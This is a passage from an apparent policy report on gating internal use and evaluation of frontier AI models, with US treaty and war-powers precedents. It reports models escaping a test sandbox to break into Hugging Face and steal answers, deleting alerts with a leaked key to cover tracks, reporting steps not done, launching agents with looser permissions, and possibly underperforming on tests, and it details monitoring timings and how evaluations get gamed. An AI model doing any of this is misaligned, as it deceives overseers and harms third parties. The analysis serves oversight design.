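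Some of that time goes into safety testing, but staff also use new models for ordinary work, including AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People also supervised the work, and some of it may have used models already on sale. Even if the true figure was half as high, a safety case written in February would have described almost none of the research Claude was leading in August.

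Internal use has also exposed serious problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task, which OpenAI's existing tests hadn't predicted. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This happened before any public release, so a gate that applied only to release would not have covered it.

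### What companies check before internal use

Anthropic has described a fixed 24-hour waiting period before wider internal use of Mythos Preview. With earlier models, it let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. During the 24 hours, only a small group could use Mythos Preview, and nobody could use it in tools that let it act on its own. Staff ran about a dozen kinds of test. They looked for signs that the model was hiding its abilities, checked how well it could evade safeguards, and had security specialists try to get it to steal its own weights. Research leaders reviewed the results before lifting the restrictions.

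The tests found no sign of consistent harmful goals. They gave early warning of some problems, such as the model's tendency to report steps it hadn't carried out. But the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff used the model under monitoring.

Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. At a rate of 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing one attempt. Clearly dishonest acts appeared in less than 0.0002% of responses, so testers would need at least 1.5 million for the same chance of seeing one. Automated tests might produce that many responses in a day, but Anthropic found that its tests lacked the variety of real use and included too few long sessions. Anthropic plans to repeat the window with future models and to run more of the tests inside the tools that staff use.

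A longer window would help, but it matters more whether anyone can block internal use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves that decision to the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, which covers an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Any model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model is riskier, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. If the company took two months after staff first used the model to make the determination, the public could wait about 90 days from first use for the analysis.

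OpenAI's rules have moved away from the word "deployment". Its older *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. At "High", OpenAI must reduce the risks before it deploys a model. At "Critical", it must have safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, is narrower and covers models deployed externally and only "in some cases" those used internally.

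OpenAI tightened its practice after a security incident in July 2026 that involved the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that depends on a model's ability and its access to tools. The company monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as one called Sol, and every use with tools for the stronger Astra. By November it was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). These rules apply whether a job is called a pilot or a deployment. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the monitored work.

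Google DeepMind (2025) said it was extending its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. Such a review is closer to the sample gate than a monitoring rule is, although people could argue over "large-scale" in the same way as "extensively".

Companies also differ on when outsiders should test a model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), a survey of AI companies, the answers include external safety tests before broad internal deployment, tests after it, and a mixture of the two.

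### Triggers that avoid the word "deployment"

A gate could depend on something more definite than deployment. The table shows when different triggers would apply in the timeline.

| Trigger | When it applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside the developer's custody | Never | Ignores all internal use |
| Access for a third party | Day 90, day 200 or never | Depends on whether agencies and contractors count |
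| First use for real work | Day 15 | People can disagree about "real work" |
| More than 100 users | Day 45 | One person can run many copies |
| More than 10,000 hours of running time | About day 40 | Copies can use up the hours very quickly |
| Permission to change code | Day 15 | Staff can copy the model's code by hand |
| Permission to start training runs | Day 120 | Applies late |

The figure for running time assumes that each of the ten engineers keeps five copies of the model working for eight hours a day. Together the copies run for 400 hours a day and reach 10,000 hours after 25 days. But 20,000 copies working at once would reach the same total in half an hour, too fast for a board to respond. Running time therefore works better as a limit that the project plans for in advance than as an alarm.

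The number of users is easy to check, but it measures the wrong thing once models can work alone. An engineer with a thousand copies of the model may have more influence over the project than 300 people who use it to draft emails. A user limit is still worth having because each extra person might misuse the model or leak its abilities.

First use for real work comes closest to what people mean by deployment, but the main difficulty is proving that it has happened. Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators could ask whether an organisation relies on a system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it has weaker safeguards than usual. They note that these tests cover the right things but depend on developers' self-reports. Mechanical limits, such as a cap on total inference compute, are easier to verify but may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

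Permissions have some of the advantages of both. The ability to change code or start training runs makes a model more dangerous, and the project's access controls already record who and what has it, so an auditor could check without interviewing anyone about purposes. But a model with no permissions can still write code for an engineer to paste in, so a gate that relied on permissions alone would miss a lot of real work.

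The recorded permissions may also be wrong. While monitoring Mythos Preview, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model started other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended. The trigger should therefore depend on what the model can actually access, and security staff would need to test that.

The best choice seems to be first use for real work or the first significant permission, whichever comes earlier. The following invented wording would replace the second half of the sample gate:

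> Nobody may use a model above the limit, inside or outside the project, until the board has approved a safety case for that use. Use begins when anyone relies on the model's output for work other than testing or studying the model, or when the model can change live code, start training runs or reach an outside network. An approval covers only the users, tasks and permissions it describes.

Under this wording, the engineers in the timeline would need approval on day 15. The last sentence would also require approval for the wider uses on days 45, 90, 120 and 200. This is similar to the permission checkpoint in the Hastings-Woodhouse design. The project could avoid five separate votes by asking at the start for permission to let up to 500 staff use the model for office work and coding, for example, and coming back to the board before giving access to another agency or letting the model start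 training runs. When the project changes the model itself, the board must also decide whether to test it again, as the next section explains.

### Early access for safety research

Safety researchers have a good objection to any gate on internal use, which is that they can't write a safety case for a model they aren't allowed to run. Kwon and Casper also warn that a rule that treats too much research as deployment could burden legitimate work and discourage useful experiments. The objection is stronger because Anthropic and OpenAI both learned important things about their models only after staff had started using them.

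Testing and ordinary use need different treatment. For testing, a narrow exemption should be enough:

> Before approval, up to 50 named people may run the model for up to 60 days to test it or study its safety. They must keep it in a closed environment, without access to live systems or outside networks. The model may carry out training runs there totalling up to 10^23 FLOP. Nobody may use its output, or any model it trains, for any other purpose. The project must send complete logs to the board, which may extend the 60-day limit.

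The limits on people and time work like the one-tonne limit in the EU's chemicals rules. They allow research but prevent it from growing into production that is still called research. The numbers are guesses that a board could adjust, but setting them before the model exists matters most. Testers get an allowance for training runs because they need to find out whether the model can do AI research. The cluster from the earlier examples performs 10^23 FLOP in about 17 minutes. That much compute is enough for many small experiments but far too little to train a frontier model.

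This exemption would cover the day 1 researchers but not the day 15 engineers, even if the engineers called their work a safety experiment. The hardest case is a safety team that wants the model to write the project's monitoring software. The purpose is good, but the project would then rely on software from a model that nobody has approved, and a flaw in that software might hide the model's own bad behaviour. The team should have to ask the board. That could slow down urgent work, so the board could consider such requests first. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it moved safety and alignment work to its new secure environments first.

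Closed testing will still miss some problems, though replaying real work can reduce the number. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a week of real prompts from its coding tools during the 24-hour window, and OpenAI reran sessions in which its long-running model had misbehaved to see whether the new safeguards caught the misbehaviour. But a replay doesn't always produce the same behaviour, and it can't include tasks nobody has yet thought to give the model.

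The project needs a trial with real users and should ask the board to approve one. A first safety case could cover perhaps 30 people and a short list of tasks, with close monitoring and a commitment to stop if something goes wrong. It would need less evidence than a case for government-wide use, because fewer people would depend on the model and staff could withdraw it quickly. The board would know about the trial, set its size and end date, and see the results before allowing further use. A pilot without board approval would lack these controls, though it might look the same to an engineer.

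Both the exemption and the trial need fast monitoring as well as a closed environment. According to EconoTimes, the Hugging Face incident showed that isolation alone couldn't contain OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the work. That can add up to an hour, which is about how long the long-running model needed to find a way out of its sandbox. For a model that the board hasn't yet approved, it would be safer for the monitoring system to pause the session automatically and for staff to decide afterwards whether to resume.

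## Reclassifying capability evaluations

A gate can also depend on what a model is able to do. In the sample gate, capability evaluations serve only as evidence for a safety case, so a model trained with less than 10^27 FLOP doesn't need any, however dangerous it is. A board might therefore add a second invented rule:

> If a capability evaluation shows that a model can break into well-defended computer systems, nobody may train it further or use it until the board approves a new safety case.

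This would cover small models, models distilled from large ones, and models that improve through better tools. But it applies only when a test produces a qualifying result, and the project normally decides what to test, how to test it and what the result means.

### How a result can fail to count

Suppose the board's test has 50 hacking tasks, and the gate closes if a model solves at least 30. The model can always solve 20 of them, has a one-in-five chance per attempt of solving each of another 20, and can't solve the last 10. If testers allow ten attempts per task, it solves about 38 on average (20 + 20 × (1 − 0.8^10)), and the gate closes. The project could avoid that result in several ways.

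| The project's choice | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Call the test exploratory | No official result, and a research note that mentions the 38 |
| Test a version from before the last month of training | 28 of 50 |
| Allow one attempt per task | 24 of 50 |
| Redefine the capability as breaking in without hints from staff | 26 of 50, because 12 solutions used hints |
| Raise the threshold to 40 after seeing the score | 38 of 50, now too low to close the gate |
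| Call the model a minor update | No test |

A project can have honest reasons to treat a test run as a trial or to raise a threshold. Engineers need trial runs to find bugs in a new test, and a threshold that seemed sensible a year ago may turn out to be far too low. These decisions become a problem when people make them after seeing the result. If a model reaches the threshold in 80% of test runs, the chance that at least one run in five falls short is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. A project that could pick its official run afterwards would therefore usually have one below the threshold to pick. A model may also underperform on purpose, so a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks a capability than a high score is that it has one.

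### How test conditions change the score

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, shows how much a test result can depend on the number of runs. One of its tests consists of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks. OpenAI ran each scenario 16 times and counted it as solved if the model succeeded at least once. By this method, a model with a 10% chance of success per run would solve a scenario 81% of the time, compared with 10% if each scenario were run only once.

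GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 scenarios (80%), while its predecessor had solved 53%. But when Irregular, an outside security company, gave it a different set of multi-stage attacks, it solved none. The model would have passed a safety gate that relied only on Irregular's set.

Refusals can also hide an ability. On one biology test, an earlier OpenAI model refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30% of the questions. OpenAI counts such responses as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a model answers half the questions correctly and refuses 30%, it scores 80% by this method and 50% if refusals count as failures.

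In one of the network scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms to finish. It then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the attack. OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model failed the repaired scenario, and the results list a failure. Repairing the test was reasonable, but the discarded run had shown that the model could find an unplanned weakness and cover its tracks, which is surely relevant to whether it's dangerous. OpenAI described the episode openly and still treated the model as highly capable, but a less open project could have dismissed the run as a faulty test.

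The version tested matters too. Irregular had a "near-final, representative version" of the model. Other testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the system that screens the model's conversations for dangerous hacking requests, but they used earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that the newer model might change some results, though probably not by much. That assumption seems fair for a test of the screening system, but it would be a poor one for a test of hacking ability, given the jump from 53% to 80% between the last of those earlier models and the one OpenAI released.

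### Interpreting a rule after the result

GPT-5.3-Codex also prompted a dispute over which safeguards an evaluation result should trigger. OpenAI treated it as the first model with "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework because it could not rule that level out. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework requires at that level. These safeguards protect against misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions. The allegation had legal weight because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

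OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

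In the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in a table column that describes the risk. A separate column lists the required safeguards, which include protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", and doesn't mention autonomy. The critics therefore seem to have the more natural reading, though OpenAI's is possible if each safeguard applies only to the risk described beside it.

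OpenAI may always have intended this reading, but it published the clarification in the safety report for the model in question. It also acknowledged there that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It still concluded that the model lacked such autonomy, whereas it assumed the model had dangerous hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out. On OpenAI's reading, the conclusion about autonomy meant that the safeguards weren't required.

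### Changing the standard

A developer can also rewrite its rules. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model for which Anthropic used its "ASL-3" protections, which include a security standard meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. Eight days before the release, on 14 May, Anthropic changed which thieves the standard had to stop, calling this "a minor revision" to a footnote. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

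Critics doubted that the change was minor, since nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees could get the access that would put them in the excluded group. They also objected that Anthropic had lowered a requirement just before having to meet it. Anthropic published the change, and the public record doesn't show whether Opus 4 would have failed the old standard. But outsiders could no longer find that out by checking whether the company had complied with its policy.

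Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an earlier change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define "warning sign evaluations" for the next capability level before it trained ASL-3 models. By 2025 its policy contained general capability thresholds for that level but not the detailed tests. A spokesperson denied that the company could change its commitments at any time, saying, "We have a defined process in place for making updates". Under that process, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board of directors approves them. This prevents a manager from changing the rules alone, but everyone involved works for or oversees the company that wants to release the model.

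Larger revisions have followed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, and now argues that some of the old commitments make sense only if other developers adopt them too. OpenAI had loosened its rules in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable protections, after previously saying it wouldn't release anything above "medium risk".

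These revisions were public, and companies do learn things that justify changing their rules. A safety gate can allow for such changes, but if the board loosens a threshold, the change should apply only to models whose training hasn't started. In the hacking example, the board could raise the threshold from 30 to 40 for the next model, but the current model's score of 38 would still close the gate.

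### Minor updates and "material" changes

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing on OpenAI’s newest* reports that a spokesperson, when asked for clarification, pointed to OpenAI's framework, which covers releases with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards don't address. The spokesperson also cited a 2023 statement that OpenAI would prioritise testing for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wanted the company to be "clearer about having backed off this previous commitment" to test fine-tuned models.

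Researchers at the security company SplxAI then tested GPT-4.1 themselves. In more than 1,000 simulated conversations with a financial-advice chatbot, it was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow misuse. This is a weakness, but it doesn't show that the model could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models, so GPT-4.1 was unlikely to be the first to reach a dangerous threshold. *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (Abdullahi, 2025) reported that the company published some safety scores in May, when it added the model to ChatGPT. By then developers had been using it for about a month.

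OpenAI was probably right about the risk, but its comparison with the industry frontier would be a bad test for a state project. That test would exempt a model as dangerous as the best one in the world, and it would exempt increasingly dangerous models as the frontier advanced. A safety gate should compare a model with a fixed level of danger.

OpenAI's framework also covers "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". But a developer may not discover an unexpected increase unless it tests the update. Fine-tuned and distilled versions of a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their capability has increased significantly. A series of small updates could all rely on the original model's evaluation result.

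Kwon and Casper describe how this could happen with a model that a company uses internally. The company assesses the model in January. In February, staff fine-tune it daily, connect it to new tools and change how they use it. By March the model may be able to do much more, but if each change counts as immaterial under the company's own criteria, the company does not have to report the difference. Under SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the developer sets these criteria and must explain in its framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

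Suppose the January model scores 40% on a hacking test, the gate closes at 50%, and the project defines a material change as a gain of 2 points. If each working day's changes add 0.25 points and the project judges them one day at a time, it never finds a material change, but the model reaches 50% after 40 working days. If the project instead applies the same 2-point definition to the total gain since the last fully tested version, it has to test again after eight working days.

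The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is better than a rule that considers each change separately. Kwon and Casper explain that developers must reassess a model when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that their earlier safety justification has been "materially undermined". They must also update their report on the model when its capabilities change materially, for example because of new tools or more inference compute. Since the standard for reassessment concerns the whole justification, many small changes could together undermine it. But developers still make that judgement themselves, and Kwon and Casper warn that they could dismiss each change in isolation. The standard is also somewhat circular, because the best evidence that an old result is out of date would often come from a new test.

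Companies once had numerical rules for when to retest a model. Hastings-Woodhouse lists rules that required retesting after a twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in effective compute, so small changes counted cumulatively. If effective compute grows by 1% a day, it doubles in about 70 days, quadruples in about 140 and reaches six times its starting level in about 180. But a new tool can make a model more dangerous without any extra training, and a rule based on training compute would not trigger a retest.

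OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved to rules that depend more on judgement. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company judges whether a release has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and its internal Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. Under Anthropic's system of periodic risk reports, the company likewise decides whether a new model is significantly riskier. Judgement can account for new tools, but an outsider could check more easily whether compute had doubled than whether a company's judgement was reasonable. A state project could use both, testing again when it judges that necessary and, at the latest, when compute has grown by a fixed multiple.

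### Tests with real effects

People sometimes call an activity a test even when it affects the outside world. OpenAI's security incident of July 2026 began during a cybersecurity test. Two of the company's models escaped from a locked-down test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test's answers (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*). OpenAI said that until then its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and large reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered all other runs that used tools. Anthropic later said it had found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

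OpenAI was running an evaluation, but the attack on Hugging Face was real, and a safety gate that exempted evaluations would have exempted it too. Under the wording proposed in the previous section, a model is in use once it can reach an outside network, so the project would need approval before any test with internet access. But OpenAI's models found their own way onto the internet, so a gate also has to cover what happens when a model gets out of a closed test.

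The break-in raised the question of whether a model's actions outside the planned test count as a result. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has "Critical" cyber capability if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards.

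Calvin told Nolan "it looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria". Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed that this was the plain reading but pointed out that the words "all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the flaws used in the break-in might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

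OpenAI reached a decision sooner with Astra, a different model that had no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability and was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and called Astra the first model to receive it, which means that neither of the models that attacked Hugging Face had been given that rating. OpenAI may have had good technical reasons for this, but a state project's gate should require the board to treat an incident as a test result if a model shows a listed capability during it.

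### Comparing the fixes

| Fix | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register tests in advance | Choosing the official run afterwards | Staff might test a copy somewhere else |
| Count every result | Hiding a result by calling the test exploratory | More false alarms |
| Set thresholds before testing | Raising the threshold or narrowing the definition | Early thresholds may be badly chosen |
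| Let outsiders choose the version | Testing an early or restricted version | Outsiders need skill and secure access |
| Close the gate when results are missing or unclear | Skipping tests or running weak ones | The gate may stay closed for a long time |

Registration has a precedent in medicine. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies must give the US regulator detailed plans for their trials before testing begins. The plan for an AI test would list the exact model version, the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the score at which the gate closes. The project's job scheduler could create most of this record automatically. An auditor could then compare the register with the scheduler's logs and ask about any unregistered job that used the hacking tasks.

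Setting thresholds in advance is difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse reviewed company frameworks in 2025 and found that only xAI had named the specific tests it would use, and even xAI hadn't decided which scores would trigger a response. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but its final decision also reflects "holistic judgment". Judgment is useful when a test turns out to be flawed, but in a state project the board should exercise it, because the teams that built the model have an interest in the answer. Hastings-Woodhouse would set reporting thresholds very conservatively until the science improves.

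Outside testers should be able to choose any version in the model's lineage, including one trained to comply with every request. They also need enough time. The US government's testers found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work, so a one-day test could easily have missed what it could do. In a state project, the testers might come from another agency of the same government, so they should at least report directly to the board.

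OpenAI's treatment of Astra shows that a developer can act on unclear results. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and, as of 18 August, was still holding back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence. It acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research. But it chose which work to pause, and it was revising its framework at the same time. In 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. According to Axios, the rewrite was still under way 11 days after the company first said that Astra might be at that level.

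A rule about unclear results needs to define "unclear", since no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. In the example with 50 tasks, the board could treat a score within three tasks of the threshold as unclear. The earlier version's score of 28 would then close the gate until further tests settled the matter. The following invented wording would replace the rule at the start of this section:

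The project must register each test for a listed capability in advance, specifying the version, tasks, tools, number of attempts and threshold. The board's testers choose the version for required tests. Every result counts, including those from exploratory tests and evidence from real incidents. If a result reaches the threshold, or a required result is missing or unclear, nobody may train the model further or expand its use until the board approves a new safety case. The project must repeat the required tests every 90 days, after adding a major tool, and whenever a weekly automatic test shows a gain of 2 points since the last full test. A looser threshold or definition applies only to models whose training has not started.

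The project could keep testing a model while the gate was closed, and people could continue any use the board had already approved unless the board suspended it.

### Would people test less?

If any bad result can stop the project, staff have a reason not to look for one. An engineer who wonders whether a model can do something alarming might not test for it, or might choose an easy version of the task. This is a serious drawback, because the project would then know less about its models than it would under a laxer rule.

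False alarms also discourage testing. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a dangerous capability, and staff run 20 independent tests on a harmless model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. People who had lost weeks of work to a false alarm would be reluctant to run more tests.

The main safeguard for required tests is that avoiding them wouldn't help, because a missing result closes the gate just as a bad one does. Staff would also have little opportunity to make the test easier, because the board's testers choose the version and the project must register the number of attempts. Hastings-Woodhouse would also have a separate team estimate risk, since its members would have less to lose from a bad result than the people building the model.

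Voluntary experiments are a harder case, since no rule can require an experiment that nobody has thought of. The board can make an alarming result less disruptive to report by promising to repeat the test quickly, perhaps within a week. If the repeat used many more runs and the combined results were clearly below the threshold, the board could approve a short update to the existing safety case. It should keep the first result on record so that the project couldn't repeat a test until it got the answer it wanted.

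Some engineers would probably still avoid awkward experiments. The board could reduce the damage by giving outside testers time for open-ended work and rewarding staff who find a dangerous ability before it appears in use. It could also check how many voluntary tests each team registers. If a team ran 40 in one quarter and 3 in the next, while its model kept improving, the board would have good reason to send in its own testers.

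## How governments have reinterpreted their own limits

Every loophole described so far works only if someone in authority accepts a convenient reading of the rule. There is no AI safety gate to study, so evidence on whether officials would do that has to come from other limits that governments have placed on themselves. The United States has left good records of how it handled a missile treaty, a law on military action and a series of policies on dangerous pathogens.

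### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against each other's long-range missiles. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Under Agreed Statement D, a note attached to the treaty, the two governments were to agree on limits before either deployed any system it might later create "based on other physical principles", such as lasers.

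President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, launched in 1983, pursued the kind of defence that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty ruled out. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said in a television interview that the treaty "approved and authorized" testing and development of systems based on new physical concepts, and prohibited only their deployment. The next day Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, reminded McFarlane in a secret memorandum, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, that officials had until then told Congress and the allies that Article V also applied to new technologies.

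Officials called the new reading "broad" because it gave the government more freedom, and they called the old one "narrow". "Permissive" and "traditional" are clearer names, since the ban covered less under the "broad" reading.

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, made the legal case for the permissive reading of the ABM Treaty. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a defence of that reading in the Congressional Record, gives the strongest argument from the text, which is that Statement D would be superfluous if Article V already covered future technologies. Both governments also agreed that "create" could include research, development and testing. Sofaer added evidence from the secret record of the negotiations, in which the US delegation had asked for strict controls on futuristic systems and the Soviets had resisted. He argued that if the Soviets had never accepted the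 traditional reading, the United States didn't have to follow it alone.

But the traditional reading also gives Statement D a purpose. Supporters of that reading thought the permission to create new systems covered only fixed, land-based ones, which the treaty allowed each side to test. Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, considered the law ambiguous but saw no need for a change, because SDI's planned five-year, $26 billion programme fitted the traditional reading. He also warned that reading sentences in isolation could backfire, because the US accusation that the Soviets were building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk depended on reading another of the agreed statements in light of the whole treaty.

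Sofaer's evidence about the Senate was weaker. According to *The Treaty Power*, by Joseph Biden and John Ritch, he first claimed that testimony at the 1972 ratification hearings supported the permissive reading. When senators showed that it didn't, he blamed "young lawyers" on his staff and then claimed that a President could disregard much of what earlier officials had told the Senate about a treaty. Biden, then a senator, led the opposition to Sofaer, and Ritch worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, so their account is partisan. But Sofaer admitted in a letter that the 1985 analysis had not given a complete picture of the hearings.

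The treaty's chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, complained that the permissive reading would gut it, and many European allies objected. Five days after McFarlane's interview, Reagan signed a secret directive, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (White House, 1985), which called the permissive reading "fully justified" but kept SDI within the traditional one. This left the government free to use the permissive reading later.

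### Pressure to use the new reading

By early 1987 some officials wanted to use it. At a National Security Planning Group meeting, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained that Delta 181, a space test originally meant to intercept a target, had been "redesigned to miss".

Even the permissive reading might not have allowed the interception. In *Broad Interpretation*, a memorandum of March 1987, Nitze pointed out that the United States already had a programme for an infrared-guided interceptor when it signed the treaty, and that nobody at the time thought the guidance system made it exempt. Some officials therefore proposed a reading "broader than the broad interpretation", under which one component based on new principles would exempt every other component in the system. Nitze asked whether Washington would accept this if the Soviets fitted new guidance to their own interceptors and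 claimed the same exemption, and wrote that common sense suggested it would not.

That December, staff at the National Security Council ordered Sofaer to give an opinion on whether interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it used "other physical principles". Sofaer wrote in *Handling of Issues Related to SBKKVs* that they wanted the opinion because it was "considered necessary in order to justify" tests that the Defense Department apparently planned to put in its next budget. The order didn't specify an answer, but everyone involved knew which one would help justify the tests.

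Sofaer didn't always give the answer officials wanted. In February 1987, the White House asked whether Reagan could now act on the permissive reading. Sofaer replied in *Whether a Proper Basis now Exists for Implementing the “Broad” View* that the legal work was "still incomplete". He wanted to give the Senate a full opportunity to respond and thought the process would take about six months.

### How the Senate responded

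The administration expected senators to accept the new reading without examining the negotiating record, and senators needed many months to get that record, as an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1986) recounted. Senator Sam Nunn then published a detailed study concluding that neither the negotiations nor the ratification hearings supported Sofaer's reading.

Nunn and Senator Carl Levin also added to the annual defence bill a provision that barred tests going beyond the traditional reading unless Congress approved them. On 17 September 1987 the Senate voted 58 to 38 to keep it. Reagan objected to the provision, and the vote was short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but it became law as part of a bill that also funded the armed forces.

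In May 1988 the Senate attached a rule known as the Biden Condition to its approval of a new treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It required the government to interpret the treaty according to the President and Senate's "common understanding" at the time of approval, based on the text and on what officials had told the Senate. The government could adopt a different reading only with the Senate's consent or a new statute.

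The permissive reading remained official policy until July 1993, when the Clinton administration told the Senate in a letter that the traditional reading was correct. *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (1994), a government fact sheet, added that the United States would clarify another boundary, between defences against long-range and shorter-range missiles, by agreement with the other parties, "not unilaterally". The permissive reading had lasted almost eight years, but Congress had blocked the tests that would have put it into practice.

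### Libya and the word "hostilities"

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives the President 60 days to end the involvement of US forces in "hostilities" unless Congress authorises it. US forces began striking Libya on 19 March 2011, and the 60 days ran out on 20 May. NATO had taken over command by then, but American aircraft were still supporting the campaign and carrying out some strikes. On 15 June the Obama administration told Congress that the operation didn't amount to hostilities and that the deadline had therefore never applied.

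Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this position before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 28 June. Congress had left "hostilities" undefined, and he called it an "ambiguous term of art" that dictionaries alone couldn't define. In *Libya and War Powers*, Koh (2011) limited the argument to the facts of the operation: the mission was narrow, US forces faced little danger, the conflict was unlikely to escalate, and the United States was using limited force. Together, these conditions might distinguish Libya from the long ground war in Vietnam that led Congress to pass the law.

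The drafting history seriously weakens this argument. According to a 1973 House committee report, the drafters replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they thought the new term was "somewhat broader in scope". When Senator Richard Lugar asked about this, Koh (2011), in *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh*, answered that US forces were engaged in an armed conflict for the purposes of international law. If every armed conflict counts as hostilities, the deadline applied. Koh could reply that the same words serve different purposes in international and domestic law, but then a law meant to limit a President's wars would not cover what the government itself called an armed conflict.

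The administration didn't challenge the deadline itself. In the same answers, Koh endorsed a 1980 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that accepted Congress's power to set a 60-day limit. This let him affirm the law in principle while arguing that it didn't apply to the campaign.

Other government lawyers disagreed with Koh. The journalist Charlie Savage reported that President Obama had overruled lawyers at the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the Office of Legal Counsel, which normally settles legal disputes inside the executive branch. The blog emptywheel's *The Charlie-Savage-Used-to-Be-Richard-Lugar’s-Intern SFRC Libya Hearing* cited his report and noted that the committee had invited the overruled lawyers, who declined to come. Koh was the only government lawyer the senators heard from, and they learned of the dissent from the press.

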